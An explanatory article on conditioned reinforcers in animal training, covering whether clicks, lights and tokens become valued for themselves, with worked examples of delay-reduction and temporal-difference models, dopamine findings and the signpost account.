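# Conditioned reinforcers in animal training, and whether secondary rewards become valued for themselves

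## Primary rewards, conditioned reinforcers and what it means to value something for itself

A conditioned reinforcer is a once-neutral stimulus that strengthens the behaviour it follows because the animal has learned to associate it with food or some other reward. Clicks, whistles, lights and plastic tokens can all become conditioned reinforcers. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1930s, first in chimpanzees and rats and later in pigeons, monkeys and people, and many animal trainers use it daily. Much of this work raises the question of whether the animal ever comes to want the click or token itself, or only the food associated with it. Engineers who give a learning program extra rewards for intermediate steps face a similar question about what the program ends up pursuing.

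Suppose a dog has never heard a clicker, a small plastic box that makes a sharp sound when pressed. For ten minutes, a trainer repeatedly clicks and a moment later gives the dog a piece of chicken, whatever the dog is doing. Soon the dog turns towards the trainer's hand when it hears the click. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which the animal learns that one stimulus goes with another and its actions don't affect whether the food comes. The next day, the trainer waits until the dog lies down on a mat, then clicks and gives it chicken. The dog starts to lie on the mat more often. This is operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on an action and makes that action more frequent. A reinforcer is any event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent.

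The chicken is a primary reinforcer because it works without having been paired with another reward. The click is a conditioned reinforcer, also called a secondary reinforcer or secondary reward. The chicken is also the click's backup reinforcer, the reward that the click signals. A token's backup is whatever the animal can exchange it for. A backup need not be primary. For example, a diploma is the backup for the school marks that count towards it, but it is not a primary reinforcer. A token that can be exchanged for food on one occasion and water on another is a generalized conditioned reinforcer.

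A reinforcer is defined only by its effect, which is to make the behaviour it follows more frequent. To find out whether a click is a reinforcer, a trainer has to click after some behaviour and count how often the dog then repeats it. Saying that the behaviour increased because the click is a reinforcer is therefore circular. A successful test doesn't establish what the click means to the dog, including whether the dog values it for itself.

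If the trainer stops giving rewards, their effects fade, which psychologists call extinction. A dog that gets neither click nor chicken for lying on the mat gradually stops lying there. If the dog keeps hearing clicks with no chicken after them, it gradually stops responding to the clicks, and the sound can no longer reinforce other behavior. Extinction does not necessarily erase what the animal learned. Rigoli (2025) points out in *On the origin of the reward function* that a response to an extinguished signal can return when the animal meets the signal in a different place, or after time has passed. Whether a conditioned reinforcer recovers its power in the same way is still an open question.

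### Three claims about the click

Someone who says a dog "likes the click" may mean only that the click strengthens behaviour, so that the dog does it more often. Bell and McDevitt (2014), in *Conditioned Reinforcement*, describe this strengthening as the one essential characteristic that researchers have traditionally assumed conditioned reinforcers to have. A sound could have this effect even if the dog did not value it at all. The click might mark the right movement as it happens, so that the dog can tell which movement earned the chicken. It might also bridge the gap until the chicken arrives, or signal how soon it will come. Bell and McDevitt treat marking, bridging and timing as alternatives or supplements to conditioned reinforcement.

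A stronger claim is that the click has value derived from food. On this view, the dog has learned a value for the click, an estimate of the reward that will follow, and works for the click because the estimate is high. The dog could hold this estimate in two ways. It might represent the click as leading to chicken and check how much it currently wants chicken. Or it might have stored a single quantity for the click, built up over past pairings, which it can use without reference to chicken. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this stored quantity a cached value. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the chicken stays as good as ever.

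The strongest claim is that the dog wants the click whether or not food follows. The click would then be a final end, something the dog wants for itself and not only for what it leads to. Rigoli supposes that a decision-maker has a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is in itself. For a person who opens the fridge to get chocolate, the chocolate might have a value of 10 and the fridge a value of zero, because the fridge is useful only as a means. Calling the click a final end means claiming that its value has risen from zero to a positive number. Philosophers have long debated the corresponding change in people, and their standard example is the miser's love of money.

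Much of the confusion between these claims arises because "derived" can describe either how a value began or what it depends on now. The dog's interest in the click certainly began with chicken, but whether the click has become an end depends only on whether that interest still relies on chicken. It may rely on chicken only in part. Rigoli reads the animal evidence as showing that a signal for food may be both a means to food and an incentive in its own right at the same time, so it is often useful to ask how much an animal would still want the signal if it no longer valued the food.

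### What Skinner and Hull meant by secondary reinforcement

In *Conditioned Reinforcement and Backward Association*, Prével, Rivière and colleagues attribute to the American behaviourist B. F. Skinner the view that a neutral stimulus develops a reinforcing value of its own through pairing with a primary reinforcer. Skinner meant the power to make behaviour more frequent, although "value of its own" sounds like the language of final ends. He regarded talk of an animal's purposes as a loose way of referring to what had followed similar behaviour in the past, so the question of what the animal was really after hardly arose for him.

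Skinner observed that people go on pursuing money, attention and games of skill after the rewards originally paired with them stop coming, and that a miser may starve before he parts with his money. This is slightly at odds with his observation that a light paired with food quickly loses its power once the food stops. But he described this persistence only in generalized reinforcers, which have been paired with several rewards. Rigoli finds that experiments give at best modest support to the idea that generalized reinforcers have special powers.

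Clark Hull, Skinner's contemporary, built his theory of learning on bodily need. His 1949 list of postulates, *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, begins with the connections between stimuli and responses that an organism has at birth, which are more likely than random reactions to end a need. Learning adds new connections: when an animal responds to a stimulus and a need then decreases, the stimulus becomes more likely to produce that response again. According to a University of Idaho lecture, Hull called this process primary reinforcement and the new connections habits. *Drive Reduction Theory (C. Hull)*, a short summary from TECFA at the University of Geneva, says that secondary reinforcement also increases habit strength. On this theory, a click can strengthen a habit, as chicken does, without the dog thinking of chicken or wanting the click. Evidence that Hull and Skinner were right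 about secondary reinforcement would therefore not be evidence that the dog values the click for itself.

### Four tests, and why none is enough alone

In the new-response test, the experimenter pairs a sound with food, then introduces an action that has never earned food, such as pressing a lever, and lets it produce only the sound. The experimenter also tests a second sound that was never paired with food, to measure how much the animal would press for any sound. If the animal presses more for the sound that was paired with food, that sound is a reinforcer. Rigoli warns against concluding more than this. The animal may press because it expects food to follow the sound, as it always has. The animal would then value the sound as a means to food, and would be wrong only about whether the sound still leads to it.

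In the withdrawal test, the experimenter keeps presenting the click without food and measures how long the animal will work for it. An animal that persists for a long time may want the click for itself, or it may just be slow to unlearn the link with food. In the simplest models of conditioning, each experience moves the learned value a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward that arrived. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the click keeps more than a third of its value after twenty presentations without food, and takes about 45 to fall below a tenth. The animal may also fail to notice that anything has changed. If food used to follow only one click in ten, at random, any ten clicks in a row had about a one-in-three chance of bringing no food even during training.

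A quick decline doesn't settle the question either. Rigoli counts conditioned reinforcers among an animal's ends and also accepts that they stop motivating choice after enough exposure without any primary reward. These views are compatible, since people also stop valuing things they once valued for themselves. An animal that stops working for the click may have valued it for itself earlier.

The devaluation test makes the food unappealing without changing the link between click and food. The experimenter feeds the animal until it is full, or pairs the food with a drug that causes nausea, and then checks whether the animal will still work for the click. A dog that wanted the click only because it led to chicken should lose interest once chicken disgusts it. Rigoli takes persistence after devaluation as proof that the stimulus has become valuable in itself. This is stronger evidence than persistence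 when food is merely withheld, but his own review contains reasons for caution. In one experiment he describes, rats had only ever eaten a certain food while hungry. When they were full, they pressed a lever for it as often as hungry rats did, so long as no food arrived. Once pressing delivered food, they stopped within a few trials, because eating it while full taught them that it was worth little to them in that state.

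Habit can produce the same persistence. After long training, an action that earns food often continues when the animal no longer wants the food. An experimenter can rule out habit by first putting the animal off the food and then offering a new action that produces the click, since the animal has had no chance to form a habit of performing it. Rigoli relies on an experiment of this design, but it does not rule out an outdated estimate of the food's value. The click's cached value was learned when the animal still wanted the food, and if the animal fell ill with no click sounding, nothing has since revised it. Rigoli answers that a cached value that guides choice has in effect become part of the reward function, so the animal treats the click as worth having without reference to anything else. A sceptic can reply that the cached value is still an estimate of food, even if it is out of date.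 Part of this dispute is verbal, but the rest can be tested, because an outdated estimate should fall as the animal repeatedly hears the click and then meets the food it no longer wants.

Devaluation tests also present practical difficulties. Experimenters usually withhold the food during the test, since eating it would teach the animal its new value. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had free access to one of two foods for an hour, then five minutes with the levers and no reward, so that their choices would reflect what they already knew. But an unrewarded test is also a session of extinction, in which the animal can learn that its actions no longer produce food. If it stops working for this reason, the experimenter may attribute the drop to devaluation. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior during Acquisition*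 reports that this extinction effect dominated the results of ten-minute devaluation tests in mice. Both studies concerned actions that had led directly to food, but the same problem applies to actions reinforced with clicks. Generalized reinforcers are harder still to test, because if the click has also come before play or a walk, devaluing the chicken leaves its association with those rewards intact.

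The sacrifice test measures whether an animal will give up food for the click. The experimenter offers one action that yields food and another that yields the click with less food or none. Skinner's miser would pass, as would an animal that overestimates how much food the click will bring, or one that is drawn to a vivid signal before it compares the options. For the result to count as evidence that the click is a final end, the animal must have had enough experience of both options to know what it is giving up, and must keep choosing the click anyway. A refusal is weak evidence against this, because the animal may value the click for itself but want the food more.

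Persistence in these tests can come from slow unlearning, habit, failure to notice the change, or a real change in the animal's ends. These explanations predict different behaviour once the animal has had more experience. The predictions below are idealised and assume that a new end, once formed, does not itself fade.

| Source of persistence | Many clicks without food | Repeated meals of the devalued food, each after a click | A new action that produces only the click | A choice between click and food, with long experience of both |
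|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow unlearning of the click's value | Gradual decline | Gradual decline | The animal learns it, then drops it | The animal pays at first, then stops |
| Habit of an old action | The old action declines slowly | Little change at first | The animal does not learn it | The animal pays only where the old action happens to be the costly one |
| Failure to notice the change | Sharp drop once the change is plain | Sharp drop after the first meals | The animal learns it until the change is plain | The animal stops paying |
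| Change of ends | Work continues | Work continues | The animal learns it and keeps it up | The animal pays, up to some price |

The hardest of these explanations to tell apart are that the animal is unlearning slowly and that it has come to value the secondary reward for itself. If it learns a new action to get the reward, old habit can't be the reason, and a few meals can correct a failure to notice. But a decline too slow to show up during an experiment looks the same as no decline.

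## How a neutral stimulus comes to reinforce behaviour

Hearing clicks and getting food in the same session is not enough to make the click a reinforcer. Rats that have received food without ever hearing a tone, or have heard it mainly when no food was coming, do not later press a lever to hear it.

How much a dog learns about a click depends on how much more likely food is after the click than without it. Suppose chicken follows eight clicks in ten. If the dog hardly ever gets chicken at other times, the click is very informative. If chicken also arrives in eight out of ten similar periods without a click, the click doesn't change the chance of chicken, and the dog should learn little about it. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a theoretical paper about behaviour therapy, measures the same difference for actions by subtracting the probability of reward without the action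 from the probability of reward after it. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning, learning settles at a level that matches this difference under certain conditions, because the surroundings compete with the signal as a predictor. A dog that already expects chicken whenever it is in the kitchen has less to learn from a click there.

The delay between the cue and food also matters. In *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, animals responded less to cues that came 40 seconds before food than to cues that came 10 seconds before it. The experiment measured how strongly the animals anticipated food, not how hard they would work for the cue.

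When an animal has to earn its food, the gap between the action and the signal also matters. In *Responding of pigeons under variable-interval schedules*, Schaal and Branch trained three pigeons to peck a key for food that became available about once a minute. When they delayed the food by one second after the peck that earned it, the birds pecked more slowly. When they also turned the key red for half a second immediately after that peck, the birds soon pecked as fast as before, and they kept close to that rate even with delays of 3 and 9 seconds. The red light may have worked as a reward, or it may only have marked the successful peck.

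A stimulus can come before food every time and still gain little power to reinforce behaviour if another stimulus already signals the food. Egger and Miller demonstrated this in 1962, in an experiment that González, Seitz and colleagues (2021) describe in *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement*. A tone came on first, a light joined it, and both ended when the food arrived. The tone later reinforced lever pressing but the light did not, although both had been paired with food equally often. The usual explanation is that animals learn when food surprises them, and the rats already expected food by the time the light came on. González and colleagues suggest two other possibilities. The tone started longer before the food than the light did, and this timing can itself affect how well a signal reinforces. The tone alone was also more like what the rats had experienced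 in training than the light alone, since every pairing began with the tone by itself.

### Teaching a new response with a sound

In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), Skinner described rats that heard a food dispenser click whenever it delivered food, which they did not have to earn. When he later gave them a lever that produced only the click, they learned to press it. This was the first well-known use of the new-response test. Skinner later recalled, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, that he had originally made the dispenser's sound a reinforcer "unwittingly". After that, a single reward was enough to establish lever pressing, with no gradual learning curve.

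Bugelski tried a different test in the same year. He trained rats to press a lever for a food pellet and a click together, then stopped the pellets. Rats that still got the click pressed more than rats that got nothing. The click may have reinforced their pressing, but González and colleagues explain that sessions with the click also resembled the original training more closely, which alone could have kept the rats pressing. Skinner's method avoids this problem because the rats have never pressed the lever for food.

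Later experimenters often added a second lever that produced either nothing or a stimulus unconnected to food. A rat that presses only because it is restless should press both levers about equally.

González and colleagues used a single lever and divided 24 hungry rats into three groups. On each of four days, the rats received 32 pairings in which a sound and a flashing light came on together for ten seconds and a sugar pellet followed. On the next two days, the experimenters gave them a lever for the first time, in half-hour sessions. Pressing it never produced food. In one group, each press turned on the sound and light together for ten seconds. In another, it turned on only the sound. The control group had trained with a different sound, so their presses produced a sound that had never preceded food.

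Rats that could turn on both the sound and the light pressed much more than the others, by about 1.3 standard deviations compared with the group that got the sound alone and 1.7 compared with the control group. They were still ahead in the last five minutes of testing. Surprisingly, the rats that got only the sound pressed no more than the controls, even though they had heard it before food 128 times. They may have learned the sound and light as a single event, so that the sound alone seemed different, or they may have learned mostly about the light. Similarly, a click might not reinforce a dog's behaviour if its trainer always reached for the treat bag at the same moment.

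### Longer sequences of work

Animals will also complete chained schedules, in which each stage, or link, has its own signal and food comes only after the last link. Kelleher and Gollub (1962) used such chains in *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement* to analyse how primary and conditioned reinforcement are related. If the signal for the next link is a reinforcer, delaying that signal should reduce responding even when the wait for food hardly changes.

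Royalty, Williams and Fantino (1987), in *Effects of delayed conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules*, tested this with a chain of three links. In each link, a response moved the animal on only after an unpredictable interval that averaged 33 seconds, so reaching the food took at least 99 seconds on average. They then added a three-second delay between the response that completed the first link and the signal for the second. No cue marked the start of the delay.

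The three-second delay after the first link increased the total time to food by only about 3 per cent, but Royalty and colleagues found that it reduced responding in that link by an average of 77 per cent, with no systematic change in the second and third links. When they put the delay after the second link instead, responding in that link fell by an average of 59 per cent. The animals could keep responding during the delay, so the gap between their last response and the next signal was often shorter than three seconds. Even so, delaying the signal had an effect comparable to delaying food.

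Catania, Yohalem and Silverman, in *Contingency and stimulus change in chained schedules of reinforcement*, found further evidence that the next signal acts as a reward. Pigeons pecked more in the middle link of a three-link chain, where pecking brought on the next signal, than in the middle of a similar sequence whose signals changed regardless of pecking. The difference disappeared when a single signal stayed on throughout.

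A second-order schedule treats a whole stretch of work as if it were a single response. In *Conditioned reinforcement in second-order schedules*, Kelleher (1966) made pigeons complete 30 stretches of pecking for each delivery of food. In each stretch, the first peck after two minutes turned on a light for 0.7 seconds. Another version required 15 stretches of four minutes each. In both versions, the birds could get food at most once an hour. Within each stretch, they pecked slowly at first and then faster as the time for the light approached, much as pigeons do when every interval ends in food.

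This method has an advantage over the new-response test because the pigeon still gets food at the end, so the light keeps its connection with food. A rat pressing only for a sound is also learning that food no longer follows it. But the acceleration in pecking does not prove that the light is a reward, because in some later pigeon experiments a brief stimulus that never accompanied food produced a similar pattern. The light may work partly by helping the bird keep track of where it is in the sequence.

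Researchers still use second-order schedules to study how signals sustain work over long periods. In *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, mice had to respond 1, 3, 10 or 30 times, in random order, to produce a one-second combination of light and sound. Every fourth time they produced the signal, they also received sucrose. They therefore made about 44 responses for each sucrose reward, with only the brief signal in between.

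### How much a signal is worth

Edmund Fantino proposed a way to calculate how strongly a signal should reinforce behaviour. His delay-reduction hypothesis, as Preston and Fantino (1991) state it in *Conditioned reinforcement value and choice*, is that the value of a signal depends on how long food will take once the signal appears, relative to the average wait for food in that situation. The value is proportional to

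(T − t) / T

where T is the average time to food and t is the time left when the signal appears. A signal is worth more when it cuts the expected wait by a larger fraction.

Suppose a pigeon can peck either of two white keys. After 60 seconds on average, either the left key turns red or the right key turns green, and the two are equally likely. Food comes 30 seconds after red and 90 seconds after green. The average wait after a colour appears is therefore 60 seconds, and the average wait from the start is 60 + 60 = 120 seconds. The value of red is (120 − 30)/120 = 0.75, and that of green is (120 − 90)/120 = 0.25. If the pigeon divides its pecks in proportion to these values, 75 per cent will go to the left key.

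Suppose the pigeon waits only 20 seconds on average for a colour to appear. T falls to 80 seconds, so red is worth 0.625 and green is worth −0.125. Green now means that food is further away than average, and the pigeon should stop pecking for it. If the initial wait is 300 seconds instead, T rises to 360 seconds. Red is worth about 0.92 and green 0.75, so only 55 per cent of pecks should go to the left key. Food always comes 30 seconds after red and 90 seconds after green, but the value of each colour changes with the wait before it. According to Preston and Fantino, most other models of the time made a signal's value depend only on the delay between the signal and food.

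Fantino (1969), in *Choice and rate of reinforcement*, used an arrangement like this, with food three times as frequent during one signal as during the other and three different initial schedules. Fantino and Davison (1983), in *Choice*, later tested the hypothesis with six pigeons in 56 conditions. On a preference scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were accurate when the initial schedules for the two keys were equal, with an average error of 0.04, but much less accurate when the schedules were unequal, with an average error of 0.18. A version of the formula that used the square roots of the reward rates fitted the data better.

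Something besides the wait for food must also matter. Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, trained birds on two three-link chains that began the same way. In some phases, one chain always ended in food and the other never did, and the signal in the middle link indicated which chain the bird was in. The birds responded more in the first link during these phases, although the overall probability of food had not changed. Three of the four birds responded faster in the first link than in the last, which was closest to the food. Bell and Williams attribute this to the middle signal, which had become a strong reinforcer because it reliably meant food.

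### Temporal-difference learning

Delay reduction compares an animal's prospects before a signal with its prospects after the signal appears. Temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists developed for reinforcement learning, uses a similar comparison to explain how values change from one experience to the next. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of the reward it can expect from each situation. When it moves from a situation s to the next situation, s′, it calculates a prediction error:

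δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is any reward the learner receives during the move, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the move turns out better than the learner expected, δ is positive. The learner adds αδ to V(s), where α is its learning rate. A higher α makes each experience change V(s) more.

Suppose a rat presses a lever, hears a click and then gets food. Let α = 0.5, γ = 1 and the value of the food be 1. The press and the click both start with a value of zero. On each trial, the learner updates the value of the press when the click sounds, then updates the value of the click when food comes or does not. The table shows three trials with food and two without.

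| Trial | Food | δ when the click sounds | New V(press) | δ when food comes or fails to come | New V(click) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | No | 0.375 | 0.6875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |
| 5 | No | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.4375 | 0.21875 |

On the first trial, only the click gains value, because the click is still worth nothing when the rat presses the lever. On the second trial, the click is worth 0.5, so the press starts to gain value too. After three rewarded trials, V(press) is 0.5 and V(click) is 0.875.

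On the fourth trial, the food doesn't come, but the rat can't know this when it hears the click. The click is still worth 0.875, which is more than the 0.5 the rat expected from pressing, so δ is positive and the value of the press rises to 0.6875. This is conditioned reinforcement, since a click without food has strengthened the action that produced it. When the food fails to arrive, the value of the click falls to 0.4375. On the fifth trial, the click is therefore worth less than the press, so hearing it lowers the value of the press to 0.5625.

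The press got its value from the click, which got its value from food. The reward term r for the click was zero on every trial, and every value in the table would have stayed at zero if the rat had never received food. An animal can therefore learn to work for a click, and even work harder for a short time after the food stops, without the click being a reward in itself.

The value of the press rises on the fourth trial only because training was incomplete. After hundreds of rewarded trials, the press and the click would both have values near 1. The click would then be no better than the rat expected, and the first trial without food would leave the value of the press almost unchanged.

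The same rule explains what happens in a new-response test. Suppose a rat has heard a click before food three times without pressing anything, so that V(click) is 0.875. It now finds a lever that produces only the click. The first press raises V(press) from zero to 0.4375. The second leaves it there, because V(click) has fallen to the same value, and the third lowers it to about 0.33. The rat learns a new action from the click alone, then gradually loses interest. With a smaller learning rate, the same rise and fall would take many more presses.

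The order of learning also matters in this model. If a tone comes before a click that already has a value of 0.875, the tone gains 0.4375 from the first pairing. It gains nothing if the click still has no value, and later pairings of the click with food won't change the tone's value unless the tone sounds again.

*Preconditioned cues have no value* tested both orders of training in rats. In the first experiment, the rats learned that one cue led to another, and then that the second cue led to a reward. The first cue did not reinforce lever pressing, although a cue that came directly before the reward did. In the second experiment, the rats first had four days of reward training, with 12 presentations a day of a cue followed by two sugar pellets. The experimenters then put a new cue before that cue, and the new cue reinforced pressing.

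In the first experiment, a rat could in principle have worked out that the first cue led indirectly to sugar, but that was not enough to make the cue a reinforcer. This suggests that conditioned reinforcement depends on a cached value. Rigoli describes related evidence from second-order conditioning, in which animals learned to respond to a tone that had come before a light but never directly before food. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone.

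A learned value doesn't by itself determine what an animal does. Cesarano uses a model with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic learns the value of each situation, and the actor uses the same prediction error to adjust its preference for each response. The actor also keeps a fading record of recent responses, so a response gets less credit when the first signal of reward comes later. If the record keeps 80 per cent of its strength at each time step, a response followed by a click one step later gets 80 per cent of the full credit. If food comes ten steps later without a click, the response gets only about 11 per cent. The click helps because it produces a prediction error while the record of the response is still strong.

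### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells use to communicate, and some of the cells that release it behave much like the error term δ. The best-known evidence comes from recordings by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in the 1990s. According to Cesarano's summary, dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected, at their usual rate when the animal fully expects the reward, and less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Similarly, δ in the worked example was 1 when the rat first got food, shrank as the food became more predictable, and fell to −0.875 when the food first failed to come.

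Signals for reward can also increase dopamine release, as the theory predicts if a click produces a positive error. In the mouse experiment with sucrose signals, nicotine increased both the signals' control over behaviour and the dopamine release they produced in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in learning actions. These results link dopamine to conditioned reinforcement, but the fact that both increased together doesn't establish that the dopamine release was an error signal.

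Drug experiments give more direct evidence that dopamine helps make a stimulus reinforcing. In 1980, Beninger and Phillips gave rats pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, while pairing a tone with food. The rats ate the food, but the tone did not reinforce lever pressing in a later test. It also failed to do so when the rats were given pimozide again before the test, so they had not simply learned something they could recall only while drugged. In other experiments, amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a region rich in dopamine, made rats press more for a stimulus that had predicted reward, but not for one that had occurred at random with respect to reward. Dopamine therefore appears to matter for both acquiring and using conditioned reinforcers, although these experiments can't show whether it carries a prediction error.

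The timing of dopamine may also help explain why an immediate click works well. Cesarano cites an experiment on cells in the striatum in which dopamine strengthened connections only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after another input had activated them. In his view, the first signal of reward must therefore come soon after the action, but food can arrive much later. He cautions against treating two seconds as a fixed limit for teaching, because people can learn despite longer delays when they have other reasons to connect an action with its result.

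More recent work has complicated the idea that dopamine is simply δ, because dopamine neurons differ from one another and a single number does not capture all their responses across tasks and brain regions. Cesarano also cites recent recordings from individual neurons suggesting that part of the supposed learning signal may instead regulate how vigorously an animal acts. If so, a burst of dopamine after a click might partly reflect the animal getting ready to collect its food.

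In 2022, Jeong and colleagues raised a more fundamental challenge when they proposed that dopamine in the brain's reward pathway signals causal associations between events. On their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back for events that preceded it more often than chance would explain, whereas a temporal-difference learner constantly updates a forecast of future reward. Both accounts can explain why dopamine responds to a click that reliably comes before food, so that response alone isn't evidence for one over the other. Cesarano still treats prediction errors as an important part of dopamine's role in learning, but does not claim that they account for everything dopamine does.

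## Whether the stimulus strengthens behaviour or only signals where reward lies

Prediction-error theories assume that a click changes how an animal values whatever it did just before. *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) explores an alternative, the signpost account, in which the animal uses clicks and lights to find out where food is, when it will come and how to get it. In this account, the stimuli don't strengthen behaviour at all. They work much like road signs, which guide a driver to a restaurant without needing to reward the turns already made.

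If the signpost account is right, the click never acquires reinforcing power of its own, so there is little point in asking whether a dog comes to value it for itself. Prével and colleagues connect the account with Edward Tolman, who argued in the 1930s that animals behave purposively, and list several versions from 1969 onwards.

Most experiments can't separate the two accounts, because the signal follows the same action that leads to food. A rat that presses again after a click may do so because the click strengthened pressing, or because it signalled that pressing leads to food. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to arrange for one action to produce a signal that food will come from a different action.

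### A light on one side that predicts food on the other

In *Do Conditional Reinforcers Count?*, Davison and Baum (2006) trained six pigeons to peck for food at two alternatives. The birds could switch between them by pecking a centre key twice. Each session had seven periods in random order, each with a different ratio of food between the alternatives, and nothing signalled which ratio was in force. Each period lasted for ten food deliveries, and 60 seconds of darkness separated one period from the next. The birds therefore had few events from which to learn which alternative gave more food.

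In experiments of this kind, pigeons that have just got food peck almost entirely on the side that produced it, often by more than 100 pecks to one. This burst, called a preference pulse, soon fades. In Davison and Baum's first experiment, the light that normally came on with the food appeared alone in place of more and more of the food deliveries. After the light alone, the birds also shifted towards the side that had just produced it. This looks like conditioned reinforcement, but the light was also a good clue to where the next food would be, because it came more often on the side that gave more food.

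Davison and colleagues (2010), in *Stimulus effects on local preference*, separated these possibilities. Across eight conditions, they varied whether coloured lights came mostly on the richer or the poorer side, whether the bird had to peck to produce the light, and whether the light accompanied food. After a light, the birds shifted their pecks towards the side where it had appeared if lights were more common on the richer side, and away from it if they were more common on the poorer side. Pairing the light with food did not change the direction of the shift. If pairing had made the light a reward, it should have increased pecking on the side that produced it.

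Davison and colleagues limited their conclusion to signals that carry information about future conditions. In their procedure, the better side changed every ten food deliveries, so the birds had good reason to treat every event as a clue to which side was better. The experiments measured only brief shifts between two familiar actions, so a light might still help an animal learn a new one.

Food can also signal where the next food will be. When other experimenters made it likely that the next food would come from the opposite key, pigeons tended to switch keys after eating. Shahan therefore takes seriously the possibility that even primary reinforcers don't strengthen behaviour. If so, a click and a piece of chicken would guide a dog's actions in more similar ways, though the dog would still want to eat the chicken.

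### More signals without stronger behaviour

Researchers also test the strength of behaviour by disrupting it. Response rate is an imperfect measure of how strongly an animal has learned a response, because some schedules encourage faster responding. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, compare behaviour to a moving body, with resistance to change corresponding to the body's mass. Suppose a pigeon pecks 100 times a minute under one light and 50 times a minute under another. After a meal, these rates fall to 80 and 30. Pecking under the first light is more resistant because it stays at 80 per cent of its original rate, compared with 60 per cent under the second. Many experiments have found that more frequent food produces more resistant behaviour.

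Shahan and Podlesnik (2005), in *Rate of conditioned reinforcement affects observing rate but not resistance to change*, tested whether more frequent food signals make behaviour harder to disrupt. Their animals could respond to find out whether food was currently available. These responses produced the food signal more often in one part of the session than in the other, and the animals responded faster in that part. The experimenters then disrupted the behaviour by feeding the animals beforehand, stopping the signals, or giving free food between parts of the session. Responding usually fell by a similar proportion in both parts. Where there was a difference, the animals tended to persist more in the part with fewer signals.

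This result counts against strengthening only if resistance to change is a good measure of strength, and its results are inconsistent even with food. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (2025) describes some experiments in which reward size clearly affected resistance and others in which the effect depended on the context. *Signals, resistance to change, and conditioned reinforcement in a multiple schedule* reports that removing a signal from the delay before food had little effect on resistance, but adding one to an unsignalled delay increased responding. The study interprets the signal as a conditioned reinforcer, although resistance tests were meant to be a better measure of strength than response rate.

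Two-key choice experiments like Fantino's, known as concurrent chains, offer a different test. Suppose the signalled wait for food lasts a minute after either key, but one wait includes extra flashes of a light that has accompanied food. If each flash is a small reward, the bird should prefer the key that leads to the flashes. Fantino and Romanowich reviewed several studies of this question in *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007) and found no such preference. If anything, the birds were likely to prefer the other key. Fantino and Romanowich argued that the extra stimuli had no effect on choice because they didn't mean that food was any closer, and did not conclude that conditioned reinforcers are ineffective.

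Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, found that the frequency of a signal can affect behaviour. Their pigeons could work on two keys for a signal that food was available, and they divided their responses in line with how often each key produced it, even though the rate of food did not change. Pigeons usually divide their responses between two sources of food in the same way. Delay reduction, which values a signal by how much it shortens the expected wait for food, has no term for this effect. However, the birds could learn something from each signal about whether food was available, whereas an extra flash during a wait of fixed length added no information.

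### Working for a signal that brings no extra food

Psychologists call actions that produce only information observing responses. Wyckoff first studied them in a 1951 thesis, which Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022) describe in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*. His pigeons pecked a white key that gave food every 30 seconds during some periods and none during others. They couldn't tell which kind of period they were in unless they stepped on a pedal, which turned the key red if food was available and green if it wasn't. The pedal didn't affect the food, but the pigeons readily learned to use it.

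A signpost theorist could say that the pigeons were looking for a sign of whether food was available. Even learning that there was none might have saved them some useless pecking. On a stronger version of this view, animals find uncertainty unpleasant and information rewarding in itself. The other main explanation is that red became a conditioned reinforcer because it accompanied food.

These explanations make different predictions about a signal that no food is coming. When food and no food are equally likely, a signal for either outcome provides the same amount of information. If information alone were the reward, pigeons should work as readily for the signal for no food as for the signal for food. But Ajuwon and colleagues describe several experiments in which pigeons did not keep observing when they could produce only the signal for no food. *Avian Emotions* describes others in which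 pigeons pecked a key just to turn such a signal off. The information view also predicts that animals will want signals most when food is 50 per cent likely, since uncertainty is greatest then. Roper and Zentall did not find this in pigeons.

Shahan and Cunningham (2015), in *Conditioned reinforcement and information theory reconsidered*, argued that earlier researchers had measured the wrong information. They proposed measuring how much a signal reduces uncertainty about when food will come, instead of whether it will come. In the simplest form of this calculation, the amount of information in bits is

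log₂(T / t)

where T is the average time to food and t is the expected time once the signal appears, as in the delay-reduction formula.

If food comes once a minute on average, a signal that food is ten seconds away is worth log₂(60/10), or about 2.6 bits, and delay reduction gives it a value of (60 − 10)/60 = 0.83. A signal that food is a minute away is worth zero on both measures, and one that food is two minutes away is worth −1 on both. Both measures increase with T/t, the average time between food deliveries divided by the signalled wait, so they always rank signals in the same order, and a signal of a longer wait no longer counts as much as a signal of a shorter one. Shahan and Cunningham suggest that this similarity may explain why delay reduction has worked so well.

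The ratio T/t also predicts how quickly animals learn what a signal means. Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, trained 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300 and found that the number of trials the rats needed to begin responding to the signal depended on the ratio. This supports the idea that animals learn about time, but the rats were anticipating food, not working to produce the signal.

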